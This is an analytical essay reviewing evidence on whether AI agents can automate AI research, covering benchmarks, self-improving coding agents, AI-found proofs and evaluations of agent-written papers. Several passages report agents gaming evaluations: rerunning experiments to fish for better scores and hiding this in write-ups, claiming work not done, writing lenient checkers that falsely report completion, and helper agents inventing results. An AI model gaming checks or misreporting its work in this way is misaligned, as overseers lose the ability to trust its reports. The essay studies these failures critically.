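One automatically scored research task is to find better ways to train a student model on labels from a weaker teacher model. The score is how much of the gap a method recovers between the teacher's performance and that of a student trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and a student trained on correct labels scores 80%, a method that gets the student to 70% using the teacher's labels has recovered half the gap. Two human researchers spent seven days on existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, about 800 hours in total, and recovered 97%, at a cost of around $18,000.

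The result held up only partly elsewhere. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on maths problems the agents had not worked on, but 47% on coding. When Anthropic tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. The agents had used small models and a few datasets, and some of their findings apparently worked only with those. Karpathy's changes still worked on a model twice as deep, but AI companies care about the much larger move from a small open model to a commercial one.

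A later Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026), tested agents on a wider range of problems. The agents worked on reducing ten measurable faults, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is stronger evidence than beating two people on one problem, and it counts against the view that agents can only adjust settings. But the faults were "well-characterized", meaning that people had already found and described each one and built a way to measure it, which is often most of the work in safety research.

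### Whether a better system is better at the next improvement

None of the results so far requires the improved system to be better at improving AI. Karpathy's agent ran on a large commercial model and worked on a tiny one that could not have done the agent's work. GPT-5.6 Sol trained Luna, which is less capable than Sol. AlphaEvolve comes closer, because it runs on Gemini and speeds up Gemini's training, but the 1% saving only makes the next model slightly cheaper to train and doesn't by itself make it better at inventing chip code.

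The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold. In each round, the software picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions and shows it some of its failures. The agent proposes and makes a change to its own code, and the software scores the new version on programming problems. Any version that still works goes into the archive, including mediocre ones, because a change that looks poor now may lead to a good one later.

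After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of a set of real software problems, up from 20%, and on a second set the score rose from 14% to 31%. Among other things, the agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files and had learned to produce several solutions and choose between them.

Zhang and colleagues ran one version of the experiment in which the original agent made all the changes, a comparison that most such projects lack. This version produced weaker agents than the full system, in which improved agents could also make changes. This is direct evidence that some of the improved agents were better than the original at making improvements.

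This evidence also comes from favourable conditions. The score measured programming ability, which rewriting a scaffold also requires, so getting better at one was very likely to help with the other. The language model inside the agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never changed. A better scaffold can get more out of a fixed model, but the gains eventually shrink. A single run took about two weeks, so Zhang's team could not repeat it often enough to be sure how large the effect was.

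A test on whole models would give two successive models the same starting program and the same compute, have each train a new model, and compare how well the new models train the next one. Three or four generations would show whether the gains were growing or shrinking. At full size, each generation would cost as much as a commercial model, but an AI company could run the experiment on small models with something like PostTrainBench.

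Companies already run an uncontrolled version of this experiment whenever they use one model to help build the next. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study of such a case, but Anthropic's staff, chips and models all changed at the same time, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

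## What AI's results in mathematics and algorithms show

In April 2025 Patel complained that language models had memorised almost every known fact but, as far as he knew, had not "made a single new discovery". *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (Cunningham and Rush, 2026), a note for METR, quotes him to show how recently people commonly said this. If this limit were permanent, it would matter a great deal for automated research, because a program that could only rearrange what people had written might tune a team's learning rate but could not have come up with the idea of averaging checkpoints.

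In the autumn of 2026, AI models settled a series of questions that mathematicians and computer scientists had failed to answer for decades. The proofs are correct and nobody had written them before, so the strong claim that such models only recombine known text is false. These results don't show whether the same ability extends to AI research, because AI researchers can seldom be as sure of a result as mathematicians can.

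### Three proofs and how much people contributed

Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859. Aaronson (2026) gives a simple version in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. If each whole number *x* had a 1/ln *x* chance of being prime, we could calculate how many primes to expect below any given number. The hypothesis is that the true count always stays very close to that estimate. For example, there are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis limits the estimate's error to about a million.

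On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude after months of work. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of an argument. In a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he guided them to the right setting and Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". He was especially struck by Claude's suggestion to apply an operation called a theta lift repeatedly, more times for larger numbers.

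People contributed much less to the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a puzzle made of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find out whether any way of setting the *n* variables satisfies every condition. Trying all the settings takes 2^*n* steps. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is that every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. OpenAI's AI found an algorithm in October 2026 that does better. Leaving out some smaller factors, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time as:

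2^(O(*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*)))

The fraction multiplying *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so for large enough puzzles the algorithm beats 2^(*cn*) whatever the value of *c*.

Anthropic also had a refutation. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Researchers then helped improve the presentation. At the 100 tokens a minute that Aschenbrenner assumed for human thought, 14 million tokens would be about 58 working weeks. That is close to Pachocki's example of a mathematician with a year to prove a theorem. The result supports his view that models can learn to manage long searches when someone can check the final answer.

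The third result is that in October 2026 AI found faster algorithms for two problems. The first, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* integers add up to zero, and the known method took about *n*² steps. The second is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of *n* points, which took about *n*³ steps. The new algorithms disproved the widespread belief, described in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), that no algorithm could lower either exponent.

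Alpöge's months of guidance seem to be the exception. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Quanta's Konstantin Kakaes contrasted this guidance with the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt each. Cunningham and Rush point out that results from a short prompt can still depend on a lot of human expertise, which may have gone into choosing the problems, training the model and verifying the solutions.

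The models also failed far more often than they succeeded. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) counts 372 solved problems in OpenAI's release. These were fewer than 10% of the problems the AI attempted, so it must have tried more than 3,700.

### What is left of the recombination claim

Even if the models only put old ideas together in new ways, that is a large part of what researchers do, since people also build most of their proofs from known parts. There is some evidence that the models work this way. Alpöge describes his argument as a descendant of an older one by Stepanov, and the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

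The refuted hypotheses also count against the objection. Computer scientists mostly expected 3SUM to need about *n*² steps, and they built other results on that assumption. A model that only repeated its training text would have repeated the assumption too.

Some of the parts appear to be new as well. OpenAI's October release included a proof, checked in Lean, of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even approximate answers to many optimisation problems are hard to find. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. In messages that her husband quotes in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she says the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". She also found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. Unlike ChatGPT's debugging advice in 2022, which read well but was wrong, the proof was correct despite the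 poor writing.

A narrower claim, that AI cannot find new techniques on its own, has not been refuted. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, wrote two days after the announcement that he had not heard of any new technique or concept in the proof. That was early to judge 17 million lines of code, and Alpöge's own account suggests that the proof does contain something new. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow is more careful in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). He believes that the P versus NP problem needs new techniques that AI will not find on its own. In the same post, he admits that in 2022 he did not imagine that AI would find proofs at all within five years.

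These models are also trained to do more than predict text. Cunningham and Rush suggest that the change since 2025 may come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable outcomes. If so, the proofs show that a model that starts as a text predictor can learn to make discoveries, but not that predicting text is enough.

### From proofs to experiments

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how volunteers certified Alpöge's proof in four steps the day after he released it. They confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof. The first step requires human judgement, but experts had already vetted the statement, and software could do most of the rest.

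Such checks matter because models still produce convincing proofs that are wrong. Aaronson observed that several AI results had needed a retraction, and none of those had a Lean certificate.

Work on a famous conjecture therefore has three advantages. A program can check the answer, the check requires no expensive experiment, and people have already posed the question. AI research has these advantages to very different degrees:

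| Task | Can a program check the result? | What does a check cost? | Is the question already posed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a known conjecture in Lean | Yes, with near certainty | Little, for most proofs | Yes |
| Make training code faster | Yes | Minutes or hours on a few chips | Yes |
| Improve the recipe for a small model | Yes, apart from noise | Hours or days on a few chips | Yes |
| Find a recipe that works at full size | Only partly | Possibly a very large training run | Yes |
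| Decide what a future model should learn | No | Unclear | Often not |

Noise matters more than it appears to in the table. Once a checker accepts a theorem, later work can rely on it completely, so even a chain of a hundred theorems loses no certainty. Because of noise, the team in the learning-rate experiment could never be that sure of its result. A model can therefore rely on a long chain of mathematical reasoning much more than on a long chain of experiments.

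Mathematics and AI research are harder to compare in their supply of questions. Generations of mathematicians have identified the Riemann hypothesis as an important problem, explained why it matters and found strong evidence for the likely answer. An AI company has no comparable guide to which experiments are most worth running.

Models sometimes depart from the question they were given. In August 2026 an Anthropic employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of those zeros. Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but raised the figure to 67.2%. This is a small example of a useful research habit, getting something out of a failed attempt. Still, mathematicians had been trying to improve that figure for decades.

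Marcus adds that mathematics has unusually good tools. Claude and Alpöge could use Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people built over many years. Marcus doubts that the same approach would work in biology, business or robotics. He may be right about those fields, but AI research has plenty of software for measuring its results.

### How much AI research has the same advantages

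Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued after the Riemann proof that the methods behind it should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, agrees that the proof seems similar to the mathematical optimisation that improves models. But he considers that this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. That would limit AI's usefulness to a wedding planner more than to an AI company, since so much of AI research is coding.

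It also matters less in AI research than in mathematics which attempts succeed. An AI that solves 10% of a list of conjectures may leave the most important ones open. A company looking for cheaper training has less reason to care which ideas work. Suppose its agents tried 4,000 ideas and 2% worked, each making training 2% more efficient. Together, those 80 improvements would make training almost five times as efficient, if they could all be combined and all still worked at full scale.

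The theorems themselves won't make training faster, however. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. The refutation is an important discovery about what algorithms can do in principle, and evidence of what models can find, but an AI company needs programs that run faster on the chips it has.

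### Discovery rates before and after August 2026

If AI were good at finding anything that a program can check, discoveries should be speeding up in every field where results are easy to check. In August 2026, Cunningham and Rush tested this by gathering public records of discoveries and looking for a change in pace around January.

The two researchers found a sharp acceleration in software security. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, reported 9 security flaws in all of 2025 and 36 in the first half of 2026. Progress in mathematics had probably accelerated too, although it is harder to count. But the researchers found no clear acceleration in seven records of algorithmic efficiency.

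The most relevant of these is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. It is a small-scale form of AI research with a clear goal and automatic scoring that takes little compute. By August, AI had received credit for five contributions, which made up a fairly small share of the total progress. In a similar contest for image recognition, an AI system cut the record by about 23%, but human entrants had made gains of that size before.

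Cunningham and Rush were puzzled, and nobody has a complete explanation yet. People may have spent much more on using AI to find security flaws. Easy gains may also be running out in contests that people have worked on for years, which would fit the view that bottlenecks will slow the loop. Or AI companies may be keeping their best discoveries secret. The sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since early 2026 gives some support to this last explanation, because it did not show up in the public contests. But loss also depends on compute, so it doesn't directly measure improvements in algorithms.

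The note was soon out of date on mathematics. It listed six of the seven Millennium Prize Problems as open. OpenAI solved one of them, about the equations of fluid flow, in September, as reported in Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The Riemann hypothesis followed in November. OpenAI and Anthropic then each proved another long-standing conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on the same day, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Luck is an unlikely explanation when two companies' models keep reaching the same results.

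One of the seven efficiency records also improved sharply. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*^ω steps, and researchers have spent decades lowering the best proved value of ω. Six improvements after 2010 lowered it by a total of just 0.0024, to 2.371339. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind made another tiny improvement in August and that OpenAI's AI reached 2.25 in October, a drop about 50 times as large as those six improvements combined. It also reports that in November OpenAI proved 2.25 is the best possible value for arithmetic circuits, the standard model of such calculations.

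This was the only one of the seven records that a proof alone could change. The other six depend on how programs perform on real computers. Training a language model is largely matrix multiplication, but methods with such low exponents have so far been useful only for matrices too large for any computer. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1% by finding a better way to divide up multiplications of ordinary size. A run of new nanoGPT records by AI would therefore be more direct evidence of faster AI research than another famous theorem.

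## How well AI does open-ended research

Someone has to read and judge finished open-ended research, because it has no equivalent of a proof checker. How well AI appears to do therefore depends heavily on who reads the work and how closely.

### AI papers in peer review

The best-known attempt to automate the whole research process is the AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. Its language models propose an idea, run the experiments, write the paper and review it. The 2024 version needed a person to write a code template for each experiment, but the 2025 version did not. The developers submitted three of the 2025 version's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, where reviewers could not see who had written them. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Nature published the results of an upgraded version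 in March 2026, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) ("Forget it, AI can't do your research yet").

Another company, Intology, reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted for the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, which is normally harder than getting into a workshop. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that people helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and reply to the reviewers.

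These acceptances are weak evidence of how reliably either system does good research. One success in three is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The three workshop papers were also not a random sample. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, quotes the AI Scientist's developers as saying that they "selected the most promising complete output" for submission. And because agents write papers cheaply, a developer can submit many. If a worthless paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, submitting 20 would give an 88% chance of at least one acceptance, and the developer could leave the rejections unreported.

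The 10% is made up, but luck does play a large part in peer review. In 2014 and again in 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them. If the disagreements split evenly, each committee accepted about one-eighth of the papers while the other rejected them. The conference accepts about a quarter of papers, so a second committee would have rejected about half of those the first accepted.

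Reviewers also see only the paper, not the work behind it. NeurIPS asks them to examine the main arguments but not to verify every line. Fujimura cites Luo and colleagues, who found that faults such as leaked test data, or choosing what to report after seeing the results, are much easier to detect from the code and logs than from the paper alone. The two memos about the learning-rate recipe had the same problem.

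Fujimura tried to avoid selective reporting by including every run. Fujimura gave an ordinary coding agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol a broad area, societal problems that can be studied with open data, and had it choose its own question. The agent had 12 hours on a laptop to draft a paper and two more to respond to a review. All five runs produced a complete paper without research advice from a person, and AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near workshop level. Fujimura discloses that the decision to count one of the five, a pilot, came after seeing three of the later results. The bigger weakness is that the final judges were language models that read only the papers.

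The 13 trial runs before those five may be more informative, because they show what an agent does with a nearly free choice. In the first run, the instructions named no field. The agent thought of two ideas, picked a classical probability problem and finished in 12 minutes, though it had three hours. In a later run, the instructions named computer science, and the agent proposed 15 questions. Seven were about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicate data, apparently because the instructions limited the agent's own storage. Seven of the 15 also matched questions from the previous run, which the agent could not see.

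When Fujimura changed one or two sentences of the agents' instructions, the agents proposed to study very different things. Fujimura made other changes at the same time, so this was not a controlled experiment. Still, whoever writes those sentences seems to play a large part in choosing the question.

### Asking the people who posed the question

Kirgis and colleagues, who include Narayanan and Kapoor, wanted better-informed judges than conference reviewers. In their method, called shadow evaluation, researchers review an agent's attempt at a question they have spent months studying for their own paper. The paper is unpublished, so the agent cannot look up the answer.

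The study used two papers that human teams had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Such a model can lose accuracy without anyone noticing when new data stop resembling the examples it was given. The task was to design an alarm for this that didn't need the right answers for the new data and didn't go off for harmless changes.

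Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a modified version of OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Each agent had $3,000 of model credits, additional credits for renting chips, and web access. It could start other agents to help and send its drafts to several AI reviewing tools. The original deadline was five days. Both agents submitted papers that their own AI reviewer still rated "Weak Reject", so the researchers gave them a sixth day. The researchers also fixed a fault in the scaffold and asked for a more readable rewrite, but gave no help with the research.

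The authors rejected both papers:

| | Personality traits | Data-shift alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the personality paper, called its choices "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agent picked five traits, such as cheerful and verbose, for no clear reason. It trained models on text typical of each trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words, which comes close to assuming the result.

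Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the data-shift paper. Its agent had tested a few internal signals in TabPFN as warning signs, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal would. Nguyen called this "a huge leap". He agreed from his own experience that those signals don't work, so the agent apparently got its experimental results right but drew the wrong conclusion from them.

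The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and reviewed the literature well enough to impress both authors. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors, but neither agent did. Seven had expected selective reporting, but the researchers found none in the logs, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Five times, a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught it each time.

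### Five ways the agents failed

Both authors thought that the agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled their own early approaches. But the agents tested those ideas on small datasets that they had written by hand or altered artificially, and treated failure on them as decisive. Kirgis and colleagues attributed this to poor judgment about what publishable research requires. The agents started with their most ambitious idea and discarded ideas one by one, so they ended up with the least ambitious.

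This also weakens the argument that many trials can make up for a lack of taste. The earlier example assumed a test that catches 80% of real improvements. If a test is so small that it catches only 30%, an agent that drops each idea after one failure will throw away 70% of its good ideas, however many it has.

The agents also responded unimaginatively to criticism. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. It pointed out many of the flaws that Africa and Nguyen later found, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims, even though they had ample time and money to redesign the experiments.

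The agents also did not go back and start again. The data-shift agent considered and abandoned six approaches within 14 hours, then spent more than 100 hours on a paper arguing that what it had failed to build could not exist. It could have handed the question to a new agent with no memory of the failed attempts, but the agents rarely used their helpers that way. The requirement to produce a paper may have made this worse, because the agent could not simply report that it had failed.

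The agents also judged poorly how much they could do in the time. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model credits unused. One declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected its work again.

Finally, the agents forgot or ignored instructions as the work went on. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. The researchers had bought a review for each agent, but only one agent used it.

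Some of the researchers think the cause was the agents' lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into an early belief. The difference matters for forecasts because a scaffold could counter lock-in by forcing a fresh start every day or so, but it could not easily supply creativity.

To find out whether their scaffold was to blame, the researchers repeated the data-shift experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex. This time a program restarted the agent with a new review whenever it stopped early. Sol made the opposite budgeting mistake. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, so it had little left to test its best one properly and couldn't use the nearly 100 hours that remained. It did find a real dataset in which the data had shifted naturally, while the first agents had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. But the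 researchers again found that the experiments were too small and contributed nothing new. This is the researchers' own judgment, since the papers' authors scored only the Opus 4.8 runs.

### What two rejections can prove

Two papers are a very small sample, and NeurIPS rejects most human submissions. The collaborators' median guess was a 30% chance of at least a weak accept. If that were right, and the two results were independent, both papers would fail about half the time. So the rejections alone are weak evidence. The logs are better evidence, because the same faults appeared in both main runs, two earlier pilots and the run with Sol.

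No human team tried to answer either question in six days, so it is hard to say how far the agents fell short of people working under the same limits. The original work took months and used far more chip time. But a lack of time or money can't explain why the first two agents stopped, because they had much of both left.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, both of which could have biased them. Africa remarked that the agent had missed the point of his team's paper, though he said he would leave this out of a real review. The remark sounds like such bias, but his complaint about the hand-picked traits does not depend on it, and an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper made the same complaint. The groups also overlapped, because one member of the core research team was an author of the original data-shift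 paper.

The scaffold had a fault that forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other, and each restart lost some of the agent's working memory. The run with fewer restarts did not go noticeably better. Huxiu reports that some outside experts thought a stricter scaffold would solve part of the problem. The researchers had asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold after the pilots, without much success. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, much as the agents had done in their research.

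The core team's declared scepticism about runaway self-improvement could also have affected the results, because people's views can influence what they notice when reading long logs. When the study came out, the team published both reviews but withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper for the data-shift question because the original paper was not yet public, so outsiders could not check that part of the log analysis. For future studies, AI as Normal Technology invites people who disagree to join the core team as "adversarial collaborators".

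### Open questions that come with a score

Other results with the same model suggest that the kind of task matters a lot. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, September 2026) highlights ScientistTwo, a Google system that also uses Opus 4.8 for coding and experiments. Google reports that it improved on the published method in 86 of 107 problems from conference papers, at a cost of about $3,800 per problem on a subset of 33. Nine human reviewers judged 33 of its papers to be on a par with accepted ones. Google did most of the evaluation itself. Every problem also came with a dataset and a scoring program, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide for themselves what would count as evidence.

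A score is not always enough, though. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's InnovationEval, in which agents had 3,000 chip-hours each, but no internet access, to invent a new technique for training a model after pretraining. Their target was the gain from SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain on a generous reading, but it slowed down training. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding improvements that didn't count. Sol seemed to have achieved even that by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then barely mentioned them in its write-up.

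The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage, because Epoch AI chose SDPO knowing that it had worked. Most people who try to invent a training technique don't come up with anything as good. Fable 5 may also have been held back, since Kirgis and colleagues say that Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch AI was finishing the work, and both had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score of any agent, but did not match the original. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and abandoned the attempt after several bad results. So even when a model already has the idea, it may lack the persistence or skill to make it work.

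### Fifteen problems from working scientists

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of whether agents can carry out somebody else's idea. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to American national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers. To their knowledge, nobody had published these, and they thought each would merit publication if done well. About half of the follow-ups required exploration, such as finding out where a method fails, so the agent had to decide which experiment would answer the question.

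Each scientist also set conditions that a good follow-up must meet. Claude Opus 5 turned these into instructions and a checklist, which the scientists corrected in 112 places. The agents received the conditions in advance, along with the original paper and its code and data. They had no time limit and up to five chances to resume unfinished work.

To pass, a submission had to make claims that matched its code and logs (integrity), include all the required files (completeness), and meet the scientist's standard for success (sufficiency). Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, and none of the 135 submissions met all three requirements. Only one met both the integrity and completeness requirements.

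The integrity test alone eliminated 114 submissions. In 90 cases the paper did not match its code or the agreed method, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have done work it had not done. Six of the nine agents, including Opus 4.8, failed the test on every problem.

That result seems to conflict with the honesty of the Opus 4.8 agents in the shadow evaluations. Different standards may partly explain this. The researchers in the shadow evaluations looked for attempts to mislead, while Lee and colleagues also failed a paper for describing its code wrongly. The main agent in the shadow evaluations was also told to double-check its helpers' results.

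Careless checking seems to explain a good deal. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts and found that agents judged their own work too leniently in 58. In one, Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that launched the runs. It then wrote a checker that took its list of experiments from the same program, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete. Fable 5 kept relying on it. In 34 of the attempts, as in the shadow evaluations, the agent recognised a shortfall but wrote it up instead of trying to fix it.

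The score of zero out of 135 makes the agents look worse than they were, because a paper fails if it misses a single item. If a checklist had 50 independent items and a paper had a 95% chance of passing each, it would pass them all 8% of the time. Some items also concerned record-keeping, such as a dated plan or a log for every run, and 128 submissions did not meet the requirements for files or records. No human has yet written a paper on any of these problems, so it is unknown how often a scientist would get a perfect score.

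The grader was a language model, GPT-6 Astra, which graded its own papers as well as those by other agents. As a check, scientists read anonymous papers by three of the other agents. The grader agreed with all 41 of the scientists' criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal. It agreed with only about two-thirds of their criticisms about scientific quality and impact that its checklist covered. These results are a good sign that the grader recognises real faults, but they don't show that it would recognise an excellent paper.

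The problems came from quantum computing, plasma physics, chemistry, materials science and similar fields, with some from machine learning for science. An agent could fail them because it didn't know physics that an AI company would never need. But the agents' carelessness would also matter at an AI company, because other experiments there build on each result.

### Whether newer models are closing the gap

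Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that failure on tests like these is evidence about only one model on one date, and that models have tended to overcome such failures within months. Their example is Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from real scientific work. Opus 4.8 scored 10%, GPT-5.6 Sol 22%, Fable 5.1 53% and GPT-6 Astra 65%. The models' developers reported the last two scores.

Programs score those tasks automatically, however. *Into the Unknown* allows a comparison on more open work, because it tested several generations on the same problems. All the counts here are out of 15 papers:

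| | Passed every integrity check | Claimed work not done | Missed scientific targets | Share of the scientist's conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 11 | 9 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 4 | 6 | 75% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 1 | 9 | 84% |

The newer models are much more honest and thorough. The share of conditions left unmet was about a third lower for GPT-6 Astra, in use by September 2026, than for GPT-5.6 Sol, released that July. Astra may have graded its own work too leniently, but Opus 5.5 improved about as much over Opus 5 when a rival company's model did the grading.

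The number of papers that missed the scientific targets did not fall. With only 15 papers per model, a difference of three could easily be chance, so this doesn't show that Astra was worse than Sol. But if the quality of the research had improved as fast as the honesty of the papers, the improvement would probably be visible even in a sample this small. Developers can train a model to make claims that match its logs by checking one against the other, but it is less obvious how they would train it to find a method that works.

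Agents might do better at open-ended research with better scaffolds, or with less scaffolding. Gusev and Bernal Neira spent months building tools to guide agents, but the agents produced nothing worth judging. They then gave swarms of ordinary coding agents a topic, some papers and an instruction to keep making useful progress, and had results within a day. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers found no major error in what they checked, but they estimate that a full review would take them months. Until someone does that review, nobody knows how much of the work is new or useful. Much of the work is also theory, where agents can test their own reasoning with a proof or a calculation.

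A direct answer for AI research would require repeating the shadow evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat them on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, which are all older than GPT-6 Astra, but no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 agents run by 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks writing studies, mostly about small language models, and reviewing one another's work. People chose the topics and set the budgets. Almost a third of the 62 agents in the first laboratory openly corrected something they had announced before the study came out, often within hours. Maier concludes that the agents reliably found mistakes when they ran the code, but had few new ideas. Similarly, in political science, Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that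 the newest models design better studies than those a leading scholar has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions.

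## Whether AI can judge ideas and check its own results

Every round of the AI research loop depends on telling good changes from bad ones. Suppose agents propose 1,000 changes to a training recipe, of which a tenth would make the system 2% better and the rest would make it 1% worse. A judge that accepts 80% of the good changes and 10% of the bad ones lets 170 through, and the system ends up about twice as good. If the judge still accepts 80% of the good changes but 30% of the bad ones, 350 get through and the system ends up about a third as good as it was. A company with the weaker judge would also think it was doing better, because it would have recorded about twice as many improvements.

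Learning to write depends much less on this kind of judgment, because pretraining supplies the right answer at every token. Nobody knows yet whether an untried idea will work. In their survey of recursive self-improvement, Wen and colleagues list the quality of feedback and independent validation among the main constraints.

### Ideas that looked better on paper

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had 49 researchers in language processing each write up a new idea, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate ideas on the same seven topics. Experts then rated the ideas for novelty on a ten-point scale without knowing which came from AI. The human ideas averaged 4.84 and the AI ideas 5.64.

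Of 4,000 ideas the AI generated on a topic, only about 200 were distinct. Si's team also tried using models to judge ideas, with poor results, but the human judges were not much better. When separating the best ideas from the worst, reviewers agreed with one another only 56% of the time, and the best AI judge agreed with them 53% of the time.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang tested whether the ideas worked. They randomly assigned AI and human ideas to 43 other researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and then wrote a short paper. Reviewers again didn't know where the ideas had come from. Ratings fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness. The AI ideas lost their earlier lead, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

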